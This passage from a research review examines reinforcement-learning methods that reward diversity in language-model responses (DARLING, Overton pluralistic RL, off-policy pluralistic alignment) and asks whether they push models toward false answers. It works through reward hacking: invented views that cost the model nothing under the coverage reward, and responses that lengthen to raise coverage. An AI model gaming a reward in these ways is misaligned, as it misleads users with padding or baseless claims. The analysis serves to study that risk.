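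| DARLING | 4.26 | 3.53 | 1.89 | 1.33 |
| DARLING with task-specific judge | 3.89 | 3.68 | 3.32 | 2.43 |

The experiment gives no consistent evidence that the diversity reward increased the number of answers to one-answer questions. In both columns of figures, DARLING more than doubled that number, but so did training on quality alone. Compared with that training, the diversity reward added 0.26 answers on one set of prompts and removed 0.41 on the other. The reversed reward also didn't bring the number back down to where it started.

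It is unclear why quality-only training had this effect. Llama was right on about 3% of the SimpleQA questions before training, so it may often have declined to answer, and repeated refusals count as one answer. If the reward model scored confident guesses above refusals, training would have produced many different guesses. This is a conjecture, and Jain and colleagues don't report the trained models' accuracy, which could test it.

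The gains on advice and opinions are more encouraging, especially the rise from 1.36 to 3.32 on WildChat. But GPT-4o both supplied the diversity reward during training and counted the different responses afterwards, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o classifies as different.

### Rewarding a response for the views it covers

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present many views in one response. The model writes a list of perspectives and then a summary for the user. The reward has three parts, which the researchers add together:

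- up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of a reference list of views that the response matches
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of the response's views that remain after merging near-duplicates
- up to 0.2 for following the format

An embedding-based model does the matching, and each reference view can match only one view in the response. Restating a view five times therefore counts toward coverage only once.

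An invented view that matches nothing on the list adds no coverage but carries no penalty. With five reference views, the first match earns 0.6 and each of the next three earns another 0.3, so adding any view with even a small chance of matching raises the expected reward. An invented view can also raise the uniqueness reward. If one of five views is a duplicate, uniqueness is 4/5 and earns 0.1. Adding a distinct but baseless sixth view raises uniqueness to 5/6 and the reward to 0.2.

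Fu and colleagues give an example in which the trained model discusses playing video games when there is no work to do. The prompt had five reference views, and the model listed ten, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. At least five of the ten can't have added to the coverage score. They may still be reasonable, since five views hardly exhaust the subject, but the reward didn't depend on whether they were.

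The uniqueness reward also had a benefit that counts against a simple version of the charge. Without it, responses kept getting longer during training, which the researchers describe as reward hacking to raise coverage. With it, length levelled off. A diversity reward can therefore discourage padding when the padding consists of repetition. The researchers also tried giving it more weight, with these results on prompts that had five reference views:

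| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Match with the reference views (out of 100) | Uniqueness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No uniqueness reward | 53.9 | 91.4 |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0 |

A small uniqueness reward did no harm, but with equal weights the match fell by about 11 points and uniqueness rose only slightly. We can't tell from the figures what replaced the lost views. The model may have invented others or just written fewer, since a response with a single view gets a perfect uniqueness score.

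Every prompt in the training data had at least five views. Fu and colleagues dropped 247 situations that had only one or two, and used another model to add views to 3,284 that had three or four. People reviewed the additions. This makes sense for teaching a model to discuss dilemmas, but it also means the model was never trained on a case where the right number of views was one.

Fu and colleagues ran one of their tests on OvertonBench with a different prompt for the automated judge. Under the original prompt, the judge decides whether a person would feel that the response as a whole represents her view. They thought this favoured one-sided answers, so they had the judge decide whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches hers. With this prompt, their trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, the same model prompted to cover several views scored 0.337, and the much larger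 GPT-5.4 scored 0.441.

The change is reasonable for a question like car-free streets, where a fair essay shouldn't lose marks for including the other side. But for the vaccine question, it weakens the original method's only check on false balance. Under the new prompt, people who accept the consensus have little reason to mark down a response that also endorses the false view, as long as their own view is prominent. Fu and colleagues call it an adjusted setting and don't present it as a replacement for the benchmark.

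### Learning from logged responses

A developer can also train on responses that other people or models have already written, which researchers call off-policy training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, used human ratings such as "helpful" votes on reviews and added a diversity term. Their method increases the average of

(π / π₀)(η − ln π)

over the logged responses. Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under the system that produced the log, and η is the human rating. The ratio corrects for the fact that another system chose the responses. The term −ln π is the surprise from the entropy formula, so it pays the model for spreading probability over responses that it would otherwise rarely give.

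The model can earn reward only for responses in the log, which limits how much it can invent. But a false response in the log earns the diversity bonus like any other. In an idealised case where the model only chooses among logged responses, the best strategy gives each one a probability proportional to e^η, where η is its rating. If a true answer has a rating of 1 and a false one has 0, this strategy gives the false answer 27% of the time. If the ratings are 5 and 0, that falls to 0.7%. The false answer's share therefore depends on the scale of the ratings, and it also rises if voters like the answer.

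Huang and colleagues tested the method on general instructions and on reviews of films, music and games. Each instruction had three reference responses, and the method raised coverage from 0.50 to 0.55, while two standard training methods lowered it. Results on the film reviews were mixed. On Amazon film reviews, Phi-3.5's scores for helpfulness, relevance and variety of words rose, but Llama 3's helpfulness fell from 29.2 to 25.5 and its relevance from 57.7 to 48.4. People can reasonably disagree about a film, so none of this tests what the method does to a question with one correct answer.

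### Moral reasoning without a diversity reward

These training methods assume that a model needs a special incentive to preserve variety. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tested that assumption on moral reasoning, where one might expect it to hold. The study used MoReBench, a benchmark that grades responses against written criteria. It compared ordinary methods, which push a model towards the highest-scoring responses, with a distribution-matching method meant to preserve a range of them. The ordinary methods did as well or better across two model families and two kinds of task.

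The study suggests this happened because the high-scoring responses were more alike than one would expect on a moral subject. If the criteria reward a response for weighing the relevant considerations, one careful essay can meet them all, and a second essay that reaches another conclusion adds nothing to the score. The researchers conclude that developers should check whether a particular benchmark and reward call for diversity, instead of assuming so because the subject is morality. They don't conclude that diversity is unimportant. Their advice seems right, although a benchmark that grades one response at a time can't detect whether every user is getting the same moral conclusion.

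### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of the fourth premise would use settled questions that a model already answers correctly. Researchers would train two copies of the model on the same prompts, one with a diversity reward and one without, and count how often each copy gave a false answer when nobody had asked for variety. Jain and colleagues came closest to this test, but their questions were too hard for the model, and they counted how many different answers it gave without reporting how many were right. Fu and colleagues instead trained on prompts with several acceptable responses, as did Huang and colleagues.

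The evidence for the premise is therefore uneven. Experiments have shown that a higher temperature adds wrong answers, and that general requests for variety do so in some models. There is only indirect evidence, from the formulas and the padding experiments, that training on a diversity score would lead a model to dispute facts it would otherwise get right. The inference is reasonable wherever the quality check gives partial credit to fluent but false answers, but the size of the effect is unknown. An experiment to test it should include both factual questions and open ones like the one about car-free streets, because a method could pass the factual questions by making the model repeat itself on everything.
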